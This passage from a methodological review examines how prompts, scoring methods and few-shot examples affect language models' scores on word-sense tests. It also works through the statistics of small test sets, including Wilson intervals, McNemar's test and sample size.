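For 15 harder tasks, W was higher, at 0.63 to 0.87. Every prompt for those tasks included an example of the answer format, which may have raised W, but the tasks and models also differed. Each paraphrase was tested on only 100 items, so chance must explain some of the changes in rank.

An automatic paraphrase can also change a question's meaning by accident. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand, they rejected 10% for the simple language tasks and about 16% for the harder ones. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, uses a stricter procedure. One model rewrote 285 questions, two others judged each rewrite against the original, and the study kept only the 262 rewrites that both judges accepted. With these rewrites, it found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of the four models it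 tested.

### How much of the instability comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options. In the alternative method, the model wrote a reply, and a second model judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

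On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% by the conventional method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, probably a misprint for 1.7, because 12 scores with a range of 17 would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.

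Rankings became more stable too. The average rank correlation between templates, for the same four open models, was as follows:

| Questions | Option probabilities | Written replies with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The improvement may have come from having the models write their replies, which they did in only one condition, rather than from the judge. On mathematics problems, where a conventional program could recognize equivalent expressions, rankings were equally stable with the program and the judge (0.96 for both). A program that recognizes any clear form of "yes" or "no" may therefore be enough for a yes/no test such as WiC.

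A model's average score can also stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues asked people to check replies to 50 questions from each set. For 73% of the questions, the replies to the 12 templates were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, and on GPQA this share was 48%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) concludes that current models' access to knowledge still depends on surface wording. That seems compatible with these figures, even if poor scoring has exaggerated the problem.

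### One label, a fixed format or free text

Suppose a model would reply to the "excite" item with "These are different senses, one physical and one emotional." A person who read the whole reply would mark it correct, but a search for "yes" or "no" would find neither. If the probabilities of those two words were compared instead, the wrong word might have the higher probability, since the model was about to write "These".

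*My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities often do not match the answers that instruction-tuned models write, and that they are more sensitive than those answers to the format of the prompt. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers generally scored higher than first-token readings on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The wording of the answer options also affects their probabilities, so *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase, which narrows the gaps between languages.

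Asking for a one-digit answer adds a step to the task. In Cao and colleagues' test, a model that identifies "plant organ" as the broader category must also match "hypernym" to the digit 1, so it could identify the relation correctly and still choose the wrong digit.

Constrained decoding makes a model answer in the required format by blocking every token that would break it. Researchers disagree about how much this lowers accuracy. *The Format Tax* (2026) compares asking for a structured format with enforcing it, across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Asking alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of the loss to enforcement. Asking for JSON, a format with named fields and brackets, changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points in three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy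 by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for GPT-OSS-20B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

One likely reason for such losses is that a rigid format leaves no room for intermediate steps, which *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues especially harms small models. If so, models should do better when they reason freely and only their final answer is constrained. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tested this on a letter-manipulation task, and accuracy rose for all six Qwen models, for example from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B with plain-text answers. None of these studies tested word meaning, but the same approach would suit WiC, where a model could compare the two uses of a word before giving its label.

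Asking for free text can also change what is measured, because a model must produce a definition rather than recognize the right gloss in a list. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, models that scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text. Word meaning may be easier to express freely, since *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) found that models could explain words in context with up to 98% accuracy.

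A person or another language model must judge whether a free explanation matches the intended sense. A model acting as judge has to compare two descriptions of a meaning, which is close to the ability the test is supposed to measure. It also needs its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 50 judge prompts and finds that features such as length, layout and choice of verb did not predict how well different judges agreed. A researcher therefore cannot pick a reliable judge prompt by its style and has to compare the judge's decisions with those of people.

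## How scores change when examples are added

Adding examples to the prompt often makes little difference to a model's score on word sense disambiguation (WSD). Much of the evidence comes from Meconi and colleagues, who tested 16 instruction-tuned models from 2024 and early 2025 with zero, one and three examples. None of these models reasons at length before answering.

### Sixteen models on the same test

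The models had to copy the correct WordNet gloss instead of giving its number. A program compared the reply with every gloss and picked the one with the largest share of its words in the reply. Manual checks showed that the program picked the gloss the model was copying in over 99.9% of cases, so unreadable answers can explain little of the results. The three-example prompts used example words with the same part of speech as the tested word.

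The main test has 4,917 items from older WSD competitions, with corrected labels. The scores are F1, which equals accuracy when a model answers every item. A program that always chose a word's most frequent sense would score 65.2.

| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples | Change from none to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.3 | 52.5 | 60.3 | +4.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 | +0.6 |
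| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 | −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 71.0 | 72.3 | 73.4 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.8 | 74.0 | 73.5 | +0.7 |
| Phi-3-small 7B | 77.8 | 80.1 | 79.3 | +1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.3 | 75.9 | 75.3 | +1.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 76.4 | 75.8 | 75.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3 | 73.9 | 74.0 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.9 | 78.4 | 79.5 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.2 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 0.0 |
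| Gemma 3 27B | 78.8 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 78.8 | 78.5 | 79.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 80.4 | 81.2 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.9 |

Three examples raised the average score from 75.2 to 75.9. The gain was 1.5 points for the five smallest models, 0.5 for the six with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 0.3 for the five largest. A single example lowered the scores of seven models.

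Llama 3.2 1B gained the most, but the examples may mainly have helped it state its answer rather than tell senses apart. Its replies scored 60.3 with three examples. Without any examples, it scored 59.4 when the researchers picked the gloss to which it gave the highest probability instead of reading its reply.

GPT-4o's gain of 0.9 points is 42 more correct answers. Judging by the scores for each part of speech, only 4 of the 42 were for nouns, although nouns make up 59% of the test. Meconi and colleagues found the gain statistically significant, but they ran each experiment once, with settings that let a model's answers vary between runs.

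The gain did not recur on a second test, which the researchers built in case the models had seen the older test's answers in training. It has 5,549 items from 1,000 recent news sentences:

| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.2 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5 | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 84.0 | 84.2 |

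The new test also makes it unlikely that leaked answers explain GPT-4o's results. ConSeC, a system trained specifically for WSD, scored 83.0 on the old test and 82.2 on the new one. If GPT-4o had memorized the old answers, its score should have dropped more than ConSeC's on the new test, but GPT-4o overtook ConSeC.

### Templates and the order of the glosses

Before the main test, Meconi and colleagues tried 20 templates with six of the models on a smaller set of 455 items. The best template had an average score of 63.9 and the worst 58.6, a gap of about 5 points. Because these are averages over the six models, they hide larger gaps for individual models:

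| Model | Worst template | Best template | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.2 | 52.5 | 21.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 53.2 | 60.0 | 6.8 |
| Phi-3-small 7B | 60.0 | 68.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.8 | 68.6 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 72.1 | 5.3 |

The standard deviation across templates is a fairer comparison with the effect of examples than these gaps are, since the best and worst of 20 templates will differ more than two picked at random. It was 1.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for Llama 3.2 1B. For GPT-4o, adding three examples therefore had about the same effect as an ordinary change of template, and much less effect than using the worst template.

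Four of the five lowest-scoring templates included instructions to think of synonyms, or to rule out the wrong definitions, before choosing. They also included instructions to output only the chosen definition, so the model could not write out these steps. This may be why these templates scored low.

For all their other tests, the researchers used the template with the best average score. This probably raised the zero-shot scores above what a typical template would have given, leaving less room for examples to improve them. The researchers did not test whether examples help more with a poor template.

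The order of the glosses also mattered. WordNet generally lists a word's most frequent sense first, so a model that favours the first option will often be right even if it can't tell the senses apart. When the researchers shuffled the glosses, the average score of the 16 models fell from 75.2 to 72.6. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 56.3 to 40.4 and GPT-4o from 82.3 to 81.3, while Phi-3.5-mini rose by 2.3 points. On average, shuffling changed scores more than three times as much as adding examples did. Adding the sentences before and after the test sentence barely changed the average score.

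### Choosing a gloss and explaining a meaning

On 400 items chosen at random from the main test, a human expert scored 91.25% and GPT-4o scored 82.5%. Meconi and colleagues then divided the errors into serious ones and borderline ones, where WordNet's senses are very close. GPT-4o made 25 serious errors and 45 borderline ones, while the expert made 2 serious errors and 33 borderline ones. In one serious error, GPT-4o interpreted "started" in "started to cross the street" as jumping suddenly in surprise.

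The paper counts GPT-4o's 25 serious errors as correct, which raises its score to 88.75%, and concludes that the model almost matches the expert. This appears to be a mistake, because the borderline errors are the ones that might deserve credit. Counting those as correct instead would give GPT-4o 93.75% and the expert 99.5%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B explain words in context without a list of glosses. For example, the models had to say what "floor" meant in a sentence about rugs for bare floors. An expert rated these shares of the explanations as good:

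| Source of the items | Number of items | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 400 | 95.75% | 96% |
| News sentences | 100 | 98% | 97% |
| 42D, a test of specialized and rare senses | 37 | 84% | 97% |

The percentages imply that the highest score, 98%, represents 98 explanations by Llama, and that the 14-point difference between the models on 42D comes from only five items.

The scores are higher partly because an explanation does not have to rule out every similar sense. To choose a gloss, a model must pick the one WordNet's annotators preferred from several close descriptions. A good explanation of the word in its sentence may fit two of them.

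GPT-4o gave different senses for "men" in two tasks based on a sentence about five men and women ringing bells in a tower. When choosing a gloss, it picked the generic sense, any human being, instead of adult males. But when writing its own definition, it wrote "an adult male human being", which the expert rated as good as WordNet's, so the wrong choice was evidently not due to an inability to define the word.

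The score also depends on how strict the expert is. For words from the main test, 79.5% of GPT-4o's dictionary-style definitions were at least as good as WordNet's. The figure rose to 90.25% when the researchers also accepted definitions that were correct but too specific. Free explanations could be even more specific because they could refer to the sentence.

The 82.5% for choosing glosses and the 96% for explaining words are therefore not on the same scale. Most of the difference could come from fine sense distinctions, since GPT-4o's score for choosing glosses rises to 93.75% if borderline errors count as correct. A better comparison would use the same items for both tasks and have people match each explanation to a gloss without knowing which gloss the model chose.

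Human experts also have trouble with WordNet's finest distinctions. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers label difficult items independently. Their agreement was 0.537, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the researchers merged similar senses, both agreement and the models' accuracy rose.

### The same models on WSD and WiC

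Older results show that examples can have very different effects on two tests of the same knowledge. Qorib and colleagues tested three models from 2023 on both WSD and Word-in-Context (WiC):

| Model | WSD, no examples | WSD, four examples | WiC, no examples | WiC, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 51.7 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 2 13B (base) | 63.7 | 65.1 | 50.0 | 54.9 |
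| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 71.5 |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gained 12.1 points on WiC and almost nothing on WSD. The examples probably compensated for WiC's lack of a list of glosses, and they may also have corrected a bias towards "yes" or "no". They are less likely to have improved GPT-4's general grasp of word meaning, since that would have helped on both tasks.

A better zero-shot prompt might have helped GPT-4 as much as the examples did. With a different one, Hayashi measured 75.3% accuracy for GPT-4 on the same WiC test, higher than its score here with four examples. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4.

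Mistral gained 14.6 points on WSD, which fits the idea that base models benefit from seeing the form of the answer. But Llama 2, also a base model, gained only 1.4. Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, scored 71.0 on WSD with and without examples, higher than either base model.

Qorib and colleagues mainly asked whether models that generate text from left to right understand words less well than encoders, which process a whole sentence at once. DeBERTa-V3-Large, an encoder with only 0.4 billion parameters, scored 81.0 on WSD and 74.4 on WiC after training on labelled examples. It beat all three models in the table, even after Mistral and Llama received similar training. Much stronger text-generating models have appeared since, so the result is now of historical interest.

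### Slang, older meanings and rare senses

Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *The BD-LSC Dataset*, tested two OpenAI models from 2024 on ten words with both slang and standard senses. "Salty", for instance, can mean tasting of salt or annoyed. The test has more than 12,000 uses of these words from three periods, and the table shows the average accuracy over the ten words:

| Model and prompt | 1980–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2020 |
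|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 77% | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76% | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 74% | 75% | 80% |

Examples seem to have helped the stronger model, GPT-4o, and harmed the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, but leaving out a single word can reverse either result. With examples, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on "brownie" fell from 49% to 20% in the first period and from 58% to 15% in the second. Its average accuracy on the other nine words rose by about 2 points in the first period and 3 in the second. The "brownie" figures may also be copying errors, since several are identical to those for older methods in the same paper. GPT-4o's gain in the first period depends on "cucumber", where its accuracy rose from 65% to 95%. Its average for the other nine words fell by 2 points.

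With examples, GPT-4o's macro-F1 score, which gives rare senses as much weight as common ones, fell from 0.55 to 0.49 in the first period but rose from 0.44 to 0.54 in the last. The macro-F1 scores are also hard to trust. For "rodent", the paper reports that GPT-4o had an accuracy of 91% and a macro-F1 of 0.28, but with only two senses to choose from, 91% accuracy would guarantee a macro-F1 of at least 0.47.

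These examples were about the tested word itself, unlike those in the WSD tests above. The prompt for "salty" had one example for each of five senses, including a woman who was "salty" because her team had lost a championship. The test item printed with that prompt was about football fans who were still salty after a defeat. A correct answer could therefore come from the prompt rather than from prior knowledge of slang.

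Aloraini and Batista-Navarro describe their results as consistent with an earlier study of changes in word meaning, but that study found mixed effects. Periti, Dubossarsky and Tahmasebi (2024), in *(Chat)GPT v BERT*, tested GPT-3.5 on two variants of WiC. TempoWiC has 200 pairs of tweets from different dates, and HistoWiC has 140 pairs of sentences from historical texts. The scores are macro-F1:

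| Access to GPT-3.5 and test | No examples | 20 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface, TempoWiC | 0.609 | 0.636 | Not tested |
| Programming interface, HistoWiC | 0.713 | 0.693 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT website, TempoWiC | 0.580 | 0.569 | 0.500 |
| ChatGPT website, HistoWiC | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.565 |

When the researchers used the programming interface, adding examples improved scores on tweets but not on historical sentences. On the website, scores fell as they added examples. However, they ran each website test only once and put all the questions for a setting in a single chat, so even in the "zero-shot" setting the model's input included earlier questions and its own answers. The website tests are therefore an imperfect measure of what examples do.

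Examples might matter more for rare senses, but the evidence is thin. Meconi and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored only 45.6 without examples on hardEN, a set of 476 items that earlier WSD systems had all got wrong. They did not test this set with examples. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) cites earlier work in which examples that covered senses unevenly biased models towards frequent senses. For example, if a prompt illustrates the common senses of "shot" but not its use for a rocket launch, a model may overlook that sense.

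Their own system searches the web for two examples of every sense that could fit an English sentence and gives them to a model such as GPT-4o. They report better results on hardEN and 42D than any earlier system. The system also removes unsuitable senses before the final choice, so the balanced examples may not be the only cause of the improvement. Like the "salty" examples, the balanced examples also supply information about the tested word.

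### Newer models and models that reason

The best models of 2026 are much better at WSD than GPT-4o was. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models on a further corrected version of the main test used by Meconi and colleagues, and the best scored 95.6%. The new corrections changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, about 5% of the test, so they cannot explain the whole rise from GPT-4o's 83%. Accuracy also depended on how much reasoning the models did, and the researchers consider comparisons fair only between models using the same reasoning effort.

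A model that scores 95.6% without examples could gain at most 4.4 points from them, and some of those points depend on distinctions on which experts disagree. No comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts on WSD or WiC has been found for the leading models of late 2026, nor has any study of whether examples help or harm a model that reasons before it answers a question about word senses.

The nearest evidence comes from mathematics and science. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that adding examples with long worked solutions, chosen for their relevance to each problem, lowered reasoning models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Even a 32-billion-parameter model trained on solutions in the same style did worse as the number of examples grew.

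*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the apparent benefit of worked examples to faulty scoring. Common evaluation software had underestimated how well models solved school mathematics problems without examples. After the researchers corrected this, worked examples no longer improved the reasoning of recent strong models and mainly showed them what form the answer should take.

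These findings may not carry over to word senses. A worked mathematics solution can be long and may lead a model to use an unsuitable method, whereas a WSD example can be one sentence and one gloss. Short examples could also remain useful for WiC, because a model cannot work out by reasoning alone what counts as the same sense in WordNet.

### Which models and formats benefit most

Examples tend to help most when a model is weak or the prompt does not make clear what kind of answer is correct. The instruction-tuned models tested by Meconi and colleagues only had to copy a gloss from a list, and most gained less than a point from examples. Mistral's base version gained far more when it had to answer with an option number. In the seventeen-model gloss study by Cao and colleagues, Marco-Nano hardly ever gave a valid answer without examples.

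An unclear standard for the judgment can lower scores as much as an unfamiliar answer format. GPT-4 gained 12 points on WiC when examples were added, although "yes" and "no" are familiar answers. Examples also improved discrimination on the Turkish idiom test, where nearly every reply was already valid without them.

There are exceptions in both directions. Llama 2 gained little on WSD although it was a base model, and Ministral 8B lost a point. With examples, GPT-3.5 did worse on historical sentences, even though the same kind of prompt helped it with tweets. The early base model MT-NLG improved on WiC, but *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) shows that it still scored far below the 77.9% of a smaller model trained for the task.

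Stronger models have usually had more instruction tuning, so it is also hard to separate a model's strength from its familiarity with the format. Researchers could try to separate them by giving several models the same WSD items in two formats, one asking for the gloss and one asking for an arbitrary code, each with and without examples. If examples helped strong models only with the codes, the benefit would come from learning the format.

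## Uncertainty from a small number of test items

If Karakaş and Şimşek had written 147 different but equally good sentences for their Turkish idiom test, the models' scores would have been somewhat higher or lower. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between a model's measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items.

### The standard error of an accuracy

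Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and suppose that a model would get a share p of all such items right. A single answer differs from p by 1 − p if it is correct and by p if it is wrong. The average squared difference, or variance, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent items add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

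SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score. For some of the tests described earlier, this gives the following margins:

| Test | Items | Accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish test, idiomatic sentences only | 49 | 85% | ±10.0 points |
| Turkish test, all sentences | 147 | 85% | ±5.8 points |
| WiC validation set | 638 | 75% | ±3.4 points |
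| WiC test set | 1,400 | 75% | ±2.3 points |
| Main WSD test of Meconi and colleagues | 4,917 | 83% | ±1.0 points |

Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024) justifies the formula by treating the test items as a random sample from an infinite pool of questions. The Turkish sentences are not a random sample of Turkish, so their margin of error applies only to other sentences that the same researchers might have written for the same purpose. This margin also doesn't account for wrong labels or the effect of a different prompt.

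### The Wilson interval

The true accuracy, p, is unknown, so researchers usually put the measured accuracy into the formula instead. This gives misleading margins of error when the measured accuracy is near 0 or 100%. Llama found none of the 49 idioms when the prompt contained no examples, so its standard error and margin of error are both 0. That would mean Llama could never find an idiom, which 49 sentences can't prove. GPT-OSS found 3, or 6.1%, which gives a 95% interval from −0.6% to 12.8%, but a hit rate can't be negative.

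The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every value of p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy p̂, where the standard error comes from p itself and not from p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When p̂ is 0, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²). For Llama, the upper end is 3.84/52.84, so its true hit rate with this prompt could be as high as about 7.3%.

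*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual formula on simulated results with known true accuracies. With 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did so even less often. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test items, also gave intervals that were too narrow. It would be useless for Llama, which got all 49 items wrong, because every resample would also contain only wrong answers. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian method both performed well. The Bayesian method gives an upper limit of 7.1% for Llama's accuracy.

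These are the Wilson intervals for the Turkish results without examples and with the few-shot prompt:

| Model and prompt | Idioms found (of 49) | 95% interval | Correct overall (of 147) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, zero-shot | 3 | 2–17% | 98 | 59–74% |
| Qwen, zero-shot | 6 | 6–24% | 93 | 55–71% |
| Llama, zero-shot | 0 | 0–7% | 95 | 57–72% |
| GPT-OSS, few-shot | 42 | 73–93% | 124 | 78–89% |
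| Qwen, few-shot | 35 | 58–82% | 126 | 79–90% |
| Llama, few-shot | 43 | 76–94% | 98 | 59–74% |

All three models clearly found more idioms when the prompt included examples. The ranking of GPT-OSS and Qwen is much less certain. GPT-OSS got five more sentences right than Qwen in the zero-shot setting but two fewer in the few-shot setting, so the examples seem to reverse the order. But the two models would have tied in the few-shot setting if GPT-OSS had got one more sentence right and Qwen one fewer.

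The few-shot ranking also depends on the choice of score. Qwen has the higher accuracy, but GPT-OSS has the higher F1, 0.79 compared with 0.77. F1 needs its own standard error formula because it is not an average over items. The formula that Bowyer and colleagues derive gives margins of about ±0.09 for GPT-OSS and ±0.10 for Qwen. They warn that such approximations are also unreliable on small tests, but the margins are several times larger than the gap between the two F1 scores.

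### Comparing two models on the same items

The intervals above treat each model separately, although all three models classified the same sentences. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the models tend to get the same items right. Tests for independent samples leave it out, as if each model had received its own sentences, so they usually overestimate the uncertainty and may miss a real difference. If the models tend to fail on different items, the covariance can be negative, in which case these tests underestimate the uncertainty.

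McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores the items that both models got right or both got wrong, and considers only those where one model was right and the other wrong. If the models are equally good, each should win about half of these. With b items that only the first model got right and c that only the second did, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The Turkish paper prints totals, not the answers to each sentence, but the totals for each group of sentences still limit what the paired table can look like. In the few-shot setting, Qwen made 11 fewer errors than GPT-OSS on the literal sentences, so it must have been the only one of the two to get at least 11 sentences right. GPT-OSS made 7 fewer errors on the idiomatic sentences and 2 fewer on the unrelated ones, so the same is true of GPT-OSS for at least 9 sentences. This is the table with the fewest possible disagreements:

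| | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS correct | 115 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS wrong | 11 | 12 |

Here χ² is 2²/20 = 0.2, and p = 0.65. Any further disagreements would have to be split equally between the two models, which would only raise p. The same reasoning for the zero-shot setting gives at least 8 sentences that only GPT-OSS got right and at least 3 that only Qwen got right, so p is at least 0.13. Neither lead is significant, and the apparent reversal could easily be due to chance.

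The version of McNemar's test matters when the models disagree on so few sentences. When Qwen and Llama were prompted without examples, Llama found none of the idioms, so we know the whole table for the idiomatic sentences. Qwen alone was right on 6, Llama alone on none, and both were wrong on the other 43.

| Version of the test | How it works | p |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Uses the χ² formula above | 0.014 |
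| With continuity correction | Subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it | 0.041 |
| Exact | Calculates how often six fair coin tosses would all land the same way | 0.031 |
| Mid-p | Counts the observed result at half its weight in the exact test | 0.016 |

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive at most 5% of the time. The mid-p test never exceeded this rate. The standard test sometimes did, but never went above 5.4%. The exact test and the continuity correction were too cautious, with rates below 4%, so they more often miss real differences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend against both, but researchers still use them. For example, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*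 (2026) applies the continuity correction when comparing two ways of scoring the same model on the same sentence pairs.

Even a significant result may only reflect response bias, since Qwen also labelled more of the literal sentences idiomatic than Llama did.

### Two values for the same comparison

Karakaş and Şimşek compare the three models with ordinary chi-square tests. For the idiomatic sentences in the zero-shot setting, Karakaş and Şimşek report a χ² of 9.89 in one part of the paper and 6.39 in another. We can check this from the hits, which were 0, 3 and 6. If the models were equally good, we would expect each to have 3 hits and 46 misses. The squared differences from these expected counts are 9, 0 and 9 for both hits and misses, so

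χ² = 18/3 + 18/46 = 6.39

The second value, χ² = 6.39, is therefore correct. It gives p = 0.041, whereas 9.89 would give p = 0.007. The paper also applies the Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests, and the corrected value is 0.123, so the evidence that the models differed in how many idioms they found without examples is fairly weak.

The values for the literal sentences don't match the counts either. The paper reports 7.99 and 6.45, but the counts give 9.23. The conclusion stands here because the paper's corrected p-value, 0.040, matches 9.23.

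Even the correct χ² comes from a test that does not fit the data, because the models were tested on the same idioms. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, notes that the ordinary chi-square test assumes independent observations, while McNemar's test is for paired ones. Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more models. For these hits, Q would be between 6.0 (p = 0.050) and 9.0 (p = 0.011), depending on how many idioms both GPT-OSS and Qwen found. All of these p-values are rough, because the approximation behind them is unreliable for such small counts.

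### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a true difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. To detect a gap of δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of items must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference for a single item. Suppose that two models score near 85% and the true gap is 3 points. If they answer different items, V is the sum of their variances, 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and each model needs about 2,200 items. If they answer the same items, V is roughly the share of items that only one of them gets right. If this share is 10%, about 870 items are enough. With 5% the number falls to about 440, and with 20% it rises to about 1,700.

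Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar benefit in real results. Across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power.

On a test with 147 items and scores near 85%, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is about 12 points for independent samples, or about 7 points for a paired test if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the items. GPT-OSS and Qwen were 1.4 points apart in the few-shot setting. Given how often these two models disagreed, detecting a true gap of that size would take more than 5,000 items.

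Another language test, WNLI, also has 147 items. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that WNLI could reliably detect only improvements of at least 5.3 points over the best model at the time. The average improvement in the papers they surveyed was 1.7 points.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. In an example from Card and colleagues, a new model is 2 points better than an old one, and the two agree on 90% of items. With 500 items, the test detects the difference only about a quarter of the time. When it does, the measured gap is on average 1.9 times the true one, because only an unusually large gap reaches significance in a small sample. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the measured gap is on average only 1.1 times the true one. In a very small test, the worse model may even score significantly higher.

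The problem remains for newer models. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on multiple-choice questions with zero-shot prompts. Most pairs of models differed significantly, but those with nearly equal scores did not.

If a model's answers vary from run to run, researchers can reduce this noise without writing new items by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Individual answers can vary even when the total barely changes. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next, but gave the same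 verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18. Repeating questions cannot make up for a poor choice of items, and it adds little when a model almost always gives the same answer.

### Items that share a verb

The standard error formula assumes independent items, but the Turkish test repeats verbs. If a model answers correctly on one idiom with "give", it may be more likely to answer correctly on the next. In that case, ten sentences with one verb provide less information than ten sentences with ten different verbs.

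Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with a small mathematics model and school problems generated from templates. When each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates, with 10 variants of each, it was 9.2 points.

A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between results for items that share a source. If the 49 idiomatic sentences used seven verbs, with seven sentences each, and ρ were 0.3, the variance would be 2.8 times as large. The margin of error at 85% accuracy would then grow from ±10 to ±17 points. The true correlation for the Turkish verbs is unknown. In other tests, the correlation was about 0.74 for Qiu's templates and 0.04 for programming tasks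 from the same code repository.

WiC items that share a target word could have the same problem. Researchers can estimate the correlation from the results, but the estimate is poor with only a few verbs or words. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, standard errors adjusted for shared sources were still too small when there was little data.

### The case for small matched sets

Karakaş and Şimşek acknowledge that 147 sentences is not many, but argue that a small, carefully designed test can reveal failures that do not show up in overall accuracy. They present their results as evidence of how models respond to controlled contrasts and different prompts, not as an estimate of accuracy on ordinary Turkish.

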